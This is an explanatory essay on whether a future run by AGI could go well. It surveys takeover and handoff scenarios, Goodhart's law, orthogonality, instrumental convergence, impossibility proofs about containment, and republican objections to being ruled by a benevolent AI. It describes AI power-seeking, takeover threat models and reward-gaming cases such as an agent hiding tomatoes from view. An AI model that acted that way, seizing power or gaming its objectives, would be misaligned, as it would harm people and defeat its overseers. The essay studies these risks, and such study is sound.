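# Can a future controlled by AGI avoid catastrophe, which values must survive, and how fragile are they?

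## What do "controlled by AGI", "catastrophe" and "fragile" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Most writing about its dangers is about how likely people are to lose control of it. A further question is how good the world would be afterwards. In a future controlled by AGI, AGI systems, instead of people, decide where most resources go. The result could be anything from a dead planet to a world better than people would have created by themselves.

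Some researchers expect nearly all futures controlled by AGI to be close to worthless, because human values are complex and a powerful machine that has them slightly wrong will eliminate whatever it missed. Others think a machine with roughly decent aims would produce a roughly decent world. They disagree partly about substance and partly because they use words with several meanings, especially "control" and "catastrophe".

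### How AGI could come to be in charge

Most people imagine AGI gaining control through a takeover. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales describes takeover as AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment, and asks what else must be true for AI systems' power to leave humans powerless.

People might also hand over control on purpose. In a 2026 conversation for Forethought, a research group, Matthew Adelstein argued that giving high-stakes decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future. The conversation also covered elected AI representatives and whether people should be able to take the power back. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* makes a more reluctant case. It argues that once systems are capable enough, human checks on them stop being feasible, and the remaining plan is to let them build their own successors, manage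 other risks and make the strategic decisions. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, separates handing over trust (the AIs could do terrible harm, and people rely on them not to) from handing over decisions. Both come in degrees, and people can hand over trust first. For example, an army full of AI systems that could turn on their owners has handed over a great deal of trust even if generals still give every order. AGI control in the sense above begins only when people hand over the decisions too.

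The last way AGI could come to control the future requires no person to choose it and no AI to plot it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies and states serve people partly because they need them. Someone can buy a coffee, for example, because a firm needs her work and pays her a wage. If AI systems do the work better, firms that keep close human oversight lose ground to firms that let AI make the decisions. Wages shrink as a share of income, and a state that lives off taxes on AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens.

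Real cases would probably mix these. For example, a government that gives an AI system control of its budget because its rivals have done so is acting both deliberately and under pressure.

Policy documents tend to use the term "loss of control" instead, which has a slightly different meaning. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defined it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The report distinguished "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate decisions that are too fast or opaque to oversee. People who hand control to AGI but can revoke it have not lost control in this sense, whereas a rogue program that nobody can delete is a loss of control even if it has too few resources to control the future. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared existing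 definitions and found them too diverse to yield a common one.

None of these definitions determines how good the future would be. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) acknowledges in a footnote that even an irreversible loss of control would not always end in extinction or catastrophe, though it describes the expected result as less than ideal. A takeover could in principle turn out well if the machine had good aims, and even a careful, popular handover could turn out very badly.

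### Four outcomes

An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of all or nearly all of the value the future could have had. The standard definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. His definition is slightly broader than the first because it includes every premature extinction, even one that some moral theories would consider fairly harmless.

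*Human extinction* is a narrower, biological event in which no members of *Homo sapiens* remain. It can happen without an existential catastrophe. Suppose people alter their bodies over many generations until their descendants could no longer have children with anyone alive today. *Homo sapiens* would then be extinct, but the change might be very desirable. Bostrom defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life so that such a case does not count as an existential catastrophe.

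*A future of near-zero value* can have people in it. Bostrom's example is a small population that ekes out a miserable existence in a wrecked ecosystem, surrounded by advanced technology that it never uses. If nobody can ever put this right, it is an existential catastrophe even though people survive. A wealthy future can also have near-zero value. In another of his cases, machines replace biological minds and build a rich, capable civilisation but have no conscious experience, so arguably nobody is there to enjoy any of it.

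*A tolerable future far below the best* is harder to picture because it may not look like a failure. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version in which people stay prosperous, through share ownership or a basic income, while almost all economic activity goes into computing projects that have nothing to do with them. Each person's life may be better than it is now, but people have lost the ability to direct resources toward their own goals.

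*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines a *near-best future* as one with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, and a "mostly-great" future as one with at least 50%. The best feasible future is set at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The percentages are defined using gambles. For example, a future is worth exactly half as much as the best feasible one if having it for certain is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible one and near-term extinction.

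Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy, free people live at peace on a restored Earth and beyond. If that world scores below 60% on this scale, then a gamble with a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction is preferable to it. Most people would refuse that gamble, and philosophers dispute whether such a pleasant world could score that low.

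Where a future belongs on this list therefore depends partly on ethical questions that more facts about AI would not settle. If value grows with the number of flourishing lives across the galaxies, a future with Kulveit's comfortable bystanders ranks close to zero. It ranks near the top for someone who thinks a few billion good lives are most of what one could ask for.

### A school judged by its test scores

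Most arguments that a future controlled by AGI would go badly depend on what happens when a capable system pursues a goal that is nearly right. The mechanism is familiar from schools.

Parents want their children to learn. Nobody can see learning directly, so a ministry funds the school according to its test scores. The parents and the ministry each have what the field calls a utility function, a rule that gives every possible state of the world a number, with higher numbers for better states. The parents' function, if they could write it down, would rank states by what the children understand and by whether they are happy, healthy and kind. The ministry's function ranks states by the average test score. That score is a proxy, an imperfect stand-in that a system optimises in place of what people value.

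At first the proxy works. A slack school that wants better marks fills its vacant maths post and starts lessons on time, and marks and learning rise together. Then the easy gains run out. Suppose an extra hour of proper teaching adds one point to the average mark and one unit of understanding, while an hour of drilling old exam papers adds three points and no understanding. A school under mild pressure does some of each. A school that will close unless it tops the league table spends every spare hour on drilling, drops music, and encourages its weakest pupils to stay at home on exam day. Under still more pressure, someone at the school changes pupils' answers to raise their marks.

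Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process pushes the world towards the states its goal ranks highest. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once people make it a target. In the story, the test stays the same while the school searches harder among its options, and the options with the very highest marks turn out to be ones where marks no longer track learning. The law alone can't be used to predict how much learning the children lose, because that depends on what the test leaves out and what tricks are open to the school.

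Machines do this too. Thorstad (2026) retells two cases in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. One agent was rewarded for reducing the number of tomatoes it could see that needed water, so it put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but was rewarded for how high the red brick was when it let go, so it stood the brick on end and let it fall. Thorstad doubts that such cases are much evidence about far more capable machines, which need not be given their goals as one crude formula.

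### Two claims about goals and intelligence

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly. The thesis is the usual reply to the objection that a really intelligent machine would notice it was pursuing the wrong goal. The machine might understand perfectly that its makers wanted something else and have no motive to act on that.

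The thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom adds in a note that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent machine any goal one likes would be easy in practice. It also does not establish which goals real machines will have, or that bizarre ones are likely. Bostrom also suggests that a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with humane values, but that is a separate claim about engineering and needs its own evidence.

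Distinguishing possibility from likelihood also helps with the objections. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls Bostrom's example of a paperclip-making superintelligence highly unrealistic, because what an evolved creature learns depends on what it needs, so its intelligence comes with values built in. That may be a good reason to think some combinations of mind and goal are unlikely to arise, but it doesn't show that they are impossible, and it applies to AI systems only as far as their origins resemble evolution. Armstrong uses this distinction in *General Purpose Intelligence* to defend a narrower thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe.

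The other claim is instrumental convergence, which says that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. An agent with almost any final goal is better able to achieve it if it survives, keeps that goal, becomes more capable and acquires resources, most of which amount to power. Even a modest goal can give an agent such reasons. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can always use more resources to check that there really are 32.

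Even if power is useful for most goals, it doesn't follow that machines will take over the world. Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him with many of his goals. He would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Even fewer people want total and permanent control over humanity. An argument for catastrophe has to show that machines would want power so much, and care so little about the people in the way, that they would disempower everyone to get it. Thorstad finds no argument that shows this. That leaves the case for catastrophe incomplete, but it doesn't show that machines would share his scruples.

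Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic and put the idea into mathematics. He pictures an agent about whose goals one knows nothing, so that its utility function is in effect drawn at random, with no outcome favoured over another. An agent has more power when it can bring about a larger set of lotteries over outcomes. On most of the readings of "larger" that he examines, the random agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position than the weaker one. But many positions have no ranking. Take ten possible outcomes and two options:

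- A *veto* lets the agent strike out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely.
- A *boost* lets it raise one outcome to a chance of 1/4, with the other nine at 1/12 each.

An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome takes the veto, which removes the risk entirely, while the boost would leave a 1/12 chance of that outcome. An agent that wants only one outcome takes the boost, which gives it a 1/4 chance of getting that outcome, compared with 1/9 from the veto. Which option gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goals, and convergence predicts nothing unless we know something about them.

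Tarsney finds that the prediction is stronger when near-absolute power is within reach, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. The prediction may be uninformative when an AGI has many rivals of similar strength, a limit Bostrom had also noted. Convergence therefore matters most for takeover. If people have already given AGI control, it has no power left to seize, and the pressing question is what goals it has. Convergence still gives a reason to fear a ruler that is merely indifferent to people, since they occupy land and use energy that it could use for other purposes.

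### Complexity and fragility

Complexity of value is the claim that what people care about cannot be compressed into a few simple rules. The formal measure of complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the thing being described. Fragility of value is the claim that a future optimised for slightly wrong values would have almost no worth. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose thought experiments made both claims well known, believes both, and many readers have mistaken them for a single idea.

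A complex value isn't necessarily fragile, and a simple one can be. A town's taste in food would take thousands of lines to describe, but it is robust, because a cook who has never heard of a dozen of the town's favourite dishes can still feed it very well. If a woman wants only that a certain letter reach a certain house, her value fits on one line, but it is fragile because a single wrong digit in the house number would leave her with nothing she wanted.

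The difference lies in how the parts of a value combine. If a thousand equally weighted parts add up, losing one removes a thousandth of the total, provided the lost part cannot go below zero. If two parts multiply, losing either reduces the total to zero. Complexity makes a mistake more likely, at least for anyone who tries to write the values down by hand, but it doesn't determine how much harm the mistake does. That harm also depends on optimisation pressure, as in the school, where a flawed measure did little harm until somebody optimised hard for it.

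That leaves three questions about an AGI-controlled future. Is a good outcome possible? Which values would have to survive for it to count as good? How easily would they be lost, whether through an error in the machines' goals, strong optimisation of a nearly right goal, or slow change over thousands or millions of years?

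## Has anyone proved that an AGI-controlled future must go badly?

Some researchers think a good outcome under AGI is impossible, and a few say they have proved it. Most of the mathematics they rely on is sound, but people often draw conclusions that go well beyond it. A proof would have to show that no AGI could produce a good future, however people built it and whatever its goals were. Most of the results show only that nobody can have a general guarantee of safety, or that no objective meets every demand people want to make of it. Someone can accept both and still expect a good future.

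### Checking every program for harm

The best-known argument comes from computer science. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, start from the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can take any program and any input and always say correctly which will happen. The argument then has four steps:

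1. Suppose someone has a perfect harm checker. Given any program and input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise it harms nobody. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore also reveals whether T halts.
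4. This works for every T and I, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Nothing can do that, so there is no perfect harm checker.

To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that it must be able to run any program and that at least one operation open to it harms people. They conclude that no algorithm can achieve strict containment, which lets the machine act only when it will do no harm. The press release was titled *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* (Max Planck Society), though its text gives the narrower finding that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would do harm.

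The theorem rules out a procedure that can check every program for safety, but some programs can still be proved safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. The response adds that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think the restrictions would make a machine useless for problems like epidemics and poverty. Their theorem doesn't support this claim, which is about engineering. The ability to carry out any program also isn't dangerous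 in itself, since a person with pencil and paper has it too.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the theorem in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* and show how to build systems that come with a guarantee. One method is to start with a few components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, which yields infinitely many safe systems. Another is to have a "judge" program check every output and replace any it rejects with a harmless default. As long as the system always finishes its computation, it can never produce an output that the judge rejects. The hard part is writing the judge. For an AGI that runs an economy, the judge would need a computable account of which actions are acceptable, and the guarantee is only as good as that account.

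This construction challenges the most sweeping recent claims. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) concludes that no computational approach can make AI safe, but the filter does so if "safe" means never failing a fixed judge.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a more careful result. An AI submits programs, and a gatekeeper must decide from the code which ones may run. Suppose the rule is never to open a certain safe. The gatekeeper can catch every violation by watching, because a violation happens at a definite moment. But no amount of watching can show that a program will never break the rule, and no other finite evidence can show this for every safe program. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe only if it finds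 one. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted, is that no such number exists. If the conjecture is true, the program is safe, but nobody can currently certify it.

So a program can be safe without anyone being able to show it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) likewise uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that an AGI could be safe even if its safety can't be proved within the chosen formal system. Such an argument can't rule out safe AGI, because its conclusion is that one could exist.

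Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones. That is only mildly reassuring, because an AGI is not a random program, and one trying to get past its checkers might behave like an adversary. He also shows that a time limit makes every rule checkable, but that a checker that is always right must sometimes run the program for almost the whole limit. A gatekeeper can do better if it doesn't try to classify every program. It needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none it must refuse. People choosing an AGI are in a similar position, since they need only one design they have good reason to trust and can reject any number of safe ones.

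### Yampolskiy's case that AI is uncontrollable

In *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the broadest case that humanity can't stay safely in control while benefiting from a superintelligence. He considers the hardest version of the problem, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself, because anyone who solved that could also handle the easier versions. He also argues that when human existence is at stake, only 100% safety is enough.

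His central argument is about what "control" could mean. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. The car might:

- brake at once, in the middle of the highway;
- pull over at the first safe place;
- guess that the passenger needs a toilet and drive on to a rest stop;
- ignore the question of orders altogether and drive to a gym, because it has worked out that the passenger would benefit from exercise.

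Further down this list, the car relies more on its own judgement and the passenger decides less. Yampolskiy argues that people can't have both safety and control. Human control isn't safe because people can give contradictory or malicious orders, and if the AI is in charge, people aren't in control.

Even if that is right, it rules out only the combination of human control and complete safety. Humans no longer have control in an AGI-controlled future, and Yampolskiy himself writes that losing control to AI "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk".

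Demanding 100% safety makes sense if the same small risk recurs forever. If the chance of disaster is 1% in every century, the chance of getting through a thousand centuries is about 1 in 23,000. But if the risk is 1% in the first century and halves in each one after that, the total risk never reaches 2%. So a future can be very likely to go well without ever being completely safe, provided the risk falls fast enough. We can't use computability theory to work out whether it would.

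Yampolskiy also quotes a short "theorem" that the global control problem, stopping every advanced AI everywhere from escaping control, has no solution. In the proof, someone takes an AI that has been proved safe, removes its safety features and spreads the result too widely to recall. This is a serious concern if anyone can copy powerful software. But the proof assumes that a provably safe AI can exist, and it leaves open whether such an AI, already in charge, could prevent the copying or limit the damage.

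His argument about the burden of proof is stronger. In 2020 he could find no rigorous argument that the control problem is solvable, only opinions. But he concedes that those who thought AI was uncontrollable also lacked proofs.

### Machines that need a different planet

"Substrate-needs convergence" is different because it does conclude that the future must go badly. The philosopher Forrest Landry developed the argument, and Remmelt Ellen has written much of the material explaining it. A substrate here is the physical material a system is made of. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, evolutionary pressure will gradually shape AGI to expand itself until the Earth is uninhabitable for biological life. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of Landry's work, says the process ends with the death of all carbon-based life on the planet.

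Unlike instrumental convergence, the argument is about which parts of a machine population survive and multiply, whatever anyone chooses, so it doesn't depend on the AGI having bad goals. In factories that build and repair themselves, some versions of a component would last a little longer or lead to slightly more copies of themselves, and these would become more common even if no AI planned it. Making and running hardware also favors conditions that people can't live in, such as the extreme heat used to produce chips. Over enough time, the argument goes, the machines' surroundings would come to suit them.

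The argument needs four premises. The first is that the machines can maintain and reproduce themselves without people. The second is that their parts vary in ways that affect how many copies get made. The third is that the conditions that favour the successful variants are lethal to life. The fourth is that no system of control, human or artificial, can detect and correct the changes well enough to hold them off indefinitely. The first two are plausible for a fully automated economy. The third is plausible for some processes, though a chip factory needs heat only inside its furnace, not across the planet.

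The argument therefore depends mostly on its last premise, which is also the least well supported. Landry's side argues, probably correctly, that controllers can't simulate, detect or correct everything that a complex machine population does to its environment. But a controller doesn't have to predict everything. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather. Living bodies are a mixed precedent. Selection among a body's cells favours those that divide fastest, and bodies still suppress most cancers for decades, though not forever. Defenders of the argument reply that restraint would have to hold across practically the entire machine population, since a small uncontrolled fraction could spread. An AGI that governed the planet might or might not manage that, and nobody has derived the answer, or a timescale, from the premises.

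The argument is also limited to machine ecosystems that are fully self-sufficient, so it doesn't directly cover an AGI that makes the decisions while people maintain its hardware. In a discussion under *the convergent dynamic we missed*, a defender limits it further to hardware with standardised parts, arguing that a system built like living tissue would no longer be artificial. Even a sympathetic summary, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, takes no position on whether the argument is true, though its author became less sceptical while studying it. The argument identifies a danger that good values alone wouldn't remove, but it doesn't yet prove that an AGI with good values couldn't deal with that danger.

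### No ranking that satisfies everyone

Even if an AGI faithfully pursued whatever objective people gave it, people would still have to agree on one. Famous results in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, suggest that they can't do so without giving something up.

Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent group ranking, even with three people and three options. Ann prefers parks to roads and roads to schools. Ben prefers roads to schools and schools to parks. Cath prefers schools to parks and parks to roads. Two of the three prefer parks to roads, two prefer roads to schools, and two prefer schools to parks, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule that works from people's rankings alone can always produce a consistent group ranking while meeting a few modest conditions,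 including that no single person dictates the result.

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thinks AI systems may be able to escape Arrow's theorem, partly because they might be able to compare how strongly different people feel. He is more worried about theorems from population ethics, which concern how to rank futures that contain different people. To illustrate one of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, let a welfare of 100 be a wonderful life and anything above zero a life worth living.

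| World | Population | Why it seems at least as good as the one before |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 100 | |
| B | The same 10 billion at 101, plus 990 billion at 1 | Everyone already there gains, and the extra lives are worth living |
| C | 1,000 billion people at 2 | The total is the same and everyone is equal |
| D | 1,000 billion people at 3 | Everyone is better off than in C |

Each step looks reasonable, and together they make D better than A. But most people also think that some population of wonderful lives, say A, is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, and D is full of such lives. These judgements can't all be right, so any objective that ranks every possible population must reject at least one of them. The numbers are only an illustration. The theorem requires that some large enough crowd makes the step from B to C acceptable.

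Learning the objective from people doesn't help, because people have the same conflicting intuitions. Eckersley's preferred solution is to let the AI leave some comparisons undecided. He proves that it must leave at least two undecided in any such circle. If it accepted every step from A to D and suspended judgement only on whether A is at least as good as D, the accepted steps would imply that D is better. When the AI reaches an undecided comparison, it could ask people, wait, look for a clearly better option, or do more research, but Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal.

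Nobody in the four worlds has a life not worth living. The theorem shows that no complete ranking respects all of our intuitions, not that every future is bad. It could still matter a great deal under strong optimisation, because an AGI that ranked futures by total welfare might turn a world like A into one like D, which many people would regard as a terrible loss. But governments have the same problem. Eckersley points out that the theorems apply equally to the life-year measure that Britain's health service uses and to the US environmental agency's monetary value for a life. If the theorems proved that an AGI-controlled future must go badly, they would prove the same about a human-controlled one.

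Newer results take a similar form. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Qiu that, under realistic limits on learning, no way of combining preferences can satisfy a set of natural fairness and independence conditions all at once. Some philosophers respond that people should align AI with principles produced by a fair process rather than keep looking for the one correct set of values. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, finds that more plausible but objects that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair. Agreeing on that is hard, but societies have adopted constitutions without doing so.

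### Behaviour doesn't reveal what people want

An AGI might instead work out people's values by watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observation alone can't be enough, even if the AGI can predict every human action perfectly.

Their model splits a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions. The machine observes only the resulting behaviour, *p(R)*. Suppose a woman takes the bus to work every morning. She may want to get to work and be planning sensibly. She may want to stay away from work but always choose the worst available means to her ends. Or she may want nothing and catch the bus out of habit. All three explanations fit her behaviour, and for any reward function, some planner makes it fit. Asking her doesn't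 solve the problem, because her answer is also behaviour, and if she always acts against her own wishes, she would give the wrong answer.

We can't resolve this ambiguity as scientists usually would, by choosing the simplest explanation, meaning the one with the shortest program. Reversing both the wants and the planner gives exactly the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to the program's length. The explanation on which she wants nothing is about as short as any explanation can be. The sensible one is probably longer, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the reversed and empty explanations are simple, given a reasonable programming language, but only conjecture that the sensible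 one is more complex.

A machine that doesn't know which reward function is correct could do very badly. Whatever it does, its result will fall short of the best possible one under at least one candidate reward function, by at least half the largest shortfall that any machine could have under any candidate.

The theorem rules out learning values with no assumptions about how people's wants relate to their actions. It applies to human observers too, yet people infer each other's wishes, often agree about them, and recognise when someone has acted against her own interests. They must therefore share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, hope that a small set of them would be enough, and write that their result is "no reason for despair". An AGI could learn the rest from data if it started with roughly the right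 assumptions, but it might never discover the error if they were badly wrong.

### Possible, reachable and guaranteed

There is a simple argument that a world run by an AI with the right values is a coherent idea. If people could bring about a good future through their own decisions, a machine that made the same decisions at the same moments would cause the same events. In principle, the machine would only need a finite table listing what to do in each situation, and any such table can be written as a program. So if a good future is possible, a good future in which machines make the decisions is possible too, unless it matters in itself who makes them. Substrate-needs convergence doesn't rule this out, because people could go on maintaining the machines.

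If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, a highly intelligent machine could have decent goals, even if a giant table doesn't seem like much of a mind. Yampolskiy quotes a related point from Yudkowsky, that calling friendly AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible mind, including human minds, and some humans are nice and wish they were nicer. Eckersley's theorems do imply that "the right values" can't be a complete ranking that agrees with all of our intuitions. But they could coherently be a ranking with gaps, or one that accepts some uncomfortable conclusion.

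A good AGI-controlled future may be possible in this sense and still be out of reach, because people must be able to achieve it with the methods and time they have. Every combination lock has a combination that opens it, but that is little help to someone who gets one guess. Yudkowsky thought the problem might be humanly impossible, but he thought it more likely that it was solvable and would not be solved in time. With 200 years and no penalty for failure, he said, he would feel relaxed about it. Other researchers whom Yampolskiy quotes were more hopeful. Tobias Baumann, for example, put the chance of aligning AI with its operators' goals at about 80% after allowing for other people's views. These are personal judgements, and no theorem gives a probability of success or failure.

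The impossibility results make the search harder. If people can't check arbitrary systems, they have to restrict themselves to designs they can understand or accept some risk of error. If they can't infer values from behaviour alone, they have to add assumptions, which might be wrong. Großmann adds that aligning each system wouldn't be enough, because individually aligned systems can still cause harm collectively through competition and feedback. He concludes that safety is a continuing task, not a problem that anyone can solve once. In an AGI-controlled future, much of that work would fall to the AGIs.

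A guarantee would require much more, since the proof would have to cover the machines, the world they act in and the values they serve for as long as the machines were in charge. The limits on verification rule out a fully general proof, and even a proof about one particular design would depend on assumptions about the world that could be false. People have never had such a guarantee for a future under human control either.

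## Is the loss of human control itself a catastrophe?

Suppose an AGI with good values runs the world. Nobody is hungry, and the AGI leaves people alone unless it has an excellent reason to step in. Some philosophers think this would still be a disaster, because people could live as they pleased only as long as the AGI allowed it. Others object only to the risk that the AGI's values are worse than they look.

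### Freedom under a kind master

The best-developed version of the complaint comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that goes back to ancient Rome. Philip Pettit, its leading modern exponent, compares three accounts of what makes a choice free in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024). On Thomas Hobbes's account, a choice is unfree only if something stops you from doing what you want. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. For Berlin, every option has to be an open door, including the ones you don't intend to use. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can shut the doors whenever he likes, because then you get through only with his permission.

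On this view, someone dominates you to the extent that they can interfere in your choices at will, without your control, even if they never do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of a slave who learns to read his master's moods and stays on his good side. If freedom were just the absence of interference, the slave would become freer as he got better at managing his master, which seems wrong. To make him freer, someone would have to reduce the master's power.

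Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligence. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in steps, which come to roughly this:

1. People should want to be free.
2. Nobody is free while something can interfere in their choices without their control.
3. Even a friendly superintelligence could interfere in people's choices without their control.
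4. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow argues that people would not be free under a friendly AI, even if it asked them what they want and then did it. Republicans think power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that rulers have to justify what they do and lose power if citizens aren't convinced. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort. A superintelligence might listen to every complaint and explain its decisions well, but only because it chose to. Sparrow expects people to pander to it, as dogs do to their owners, and to find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it will react.

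Sparrow assumes that people couldn't control a superintelligence. He takes this from the literature on superintelligence, where he says it is "an article of faith" that such a machine could thwart any attempt to limit its power. An AGI that is only somewhat more capable than people, or that has strong rivals, might not be able to do this, so his argument applies only to AGIs that nobody can stop.

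### A parent, a constitution and two guardians

A good parent has great power over a small child, and the child can't vote the parent out. Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that removing this power entirely would deprive children of adequate care and intimacy, which matter more than republican freedom. She still thinks parents should raise children with as little domination as they can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a relationship can be good as a whole and still have a bad part. For example, legal rights for children were an improvement because they reduced parents' arbitrary power.

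Both sides can therefore agree that domination is sometimes worth accepting. Sparrow himself allows that people might in some circumstances be right to become an AI's pets. That weakens his conclusion considerably, because people would then have to weigh the loss of freedom against whatever the AI offered. The comparison with children is also limited, because children grow up and leave, and people ruled by a permanent AGI would not.

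*A constitution that nobody can amend* divides republicans. People might write one, build an AGI to enforce it, and make both unchangeable. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the procedural account, power isn't arbitrary if effective rules that everyone knows reliably constrain it, so the AGI's power might not be arbitrary. On the democratic account, which Pettit holds, power is arbitrary unless the people subject to it control it themselves. He says they must be able to amend the constitutional framework, so he would reject a wholly unamendable one. His exception is equal citizenship, which he would make effectively unamendable so that no group can exclude another.

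The AGI could fail even on the procedural account, because no set of rules covers every case. A constitution written today probably wouldn't settle whether a person who copies her mind into a computer gets one vote or two. If the AGI always decided such cases, it would control what people are allowed to do, as a doorkeeper does.

*A guardian AI that people can dismiss* is much easier for republicans to accept. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her requests for the keys without dominating her, because he answers to her. An AGI could likewise run the economy and refuse people's immediate demands without dominating them, as long as they could dismiss it with, say, a year's notice.

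The right to dismiss the AGI would have to work in practice, which is doubtful if the AGI also counts the votes and runs the news. Everyone would also have to share that right. If only a president or the company that built the AGI could switch it off, everyone else would be at their mercy.

*A guardian AI that nobody can dismiss* leaves people unfree on Pettit's view, however well it treats them. Sparrow admits that an AGI certain never to want to harm anyone pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He argues that it would still dominate people, because it could harm them if it wanted to. To preserve their freedom, it would have to be unable to act against them, presumably because its design made it impossible to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, or that a machine with them would count as an agent. Luck replies that most people are incapable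 of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents.

Sparrow's distinction between an AGI that never wants to do harm and one that cannot want to is slight. Pettit's own definition is slightly more favorable to a friendly AGI, because he treats domination as a matter of degree that depends partly on how agreeable the powerful party finds interfering. An AGI that found interfering repugnant might therefore dominate people less than a slave owner who happens to feel kind. But Pettit also insists that a wife whose husband has legal power over her depends on his goodwill, however benevolent he is. On his view, an AGI's decency could reduce people's loss of freedom but not eliminate it.

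### Should people want to be that free?

Luck objects that Sparrow's argument would also apply to a perfectly good and all-powerful God, who could interfere in anyone's choices and whom nobody could overthrow. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist. Some people do hope that, but believers and many non-believers would find it an odd conclusion to draw from a theory of political freedom.

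Luck also imagines a future in which luxury has corrupted humanity, and people decide to attack every alien civilisation that has superintelligent AI or might soon build it. If their own AI can't act against human interests, they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. Luck thinks the future is plainly better if the AI can stop them, even though such an AI dominates humanity. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as possible without preventing a ruler from interfering when interference is right.

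Republicans can fairly reply that they don't object to someone stopping an aggressor, and that a body answerable to both humans and aliens could do so without dominating either. But the case still shows that human control can be a disaster for those who have no share in it. The case also assumes that the AI is right, and Luck isn't especially confident that a real superintelligence would be the sort of ruler he has in mind.

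### Autonomy, achievement and meaning

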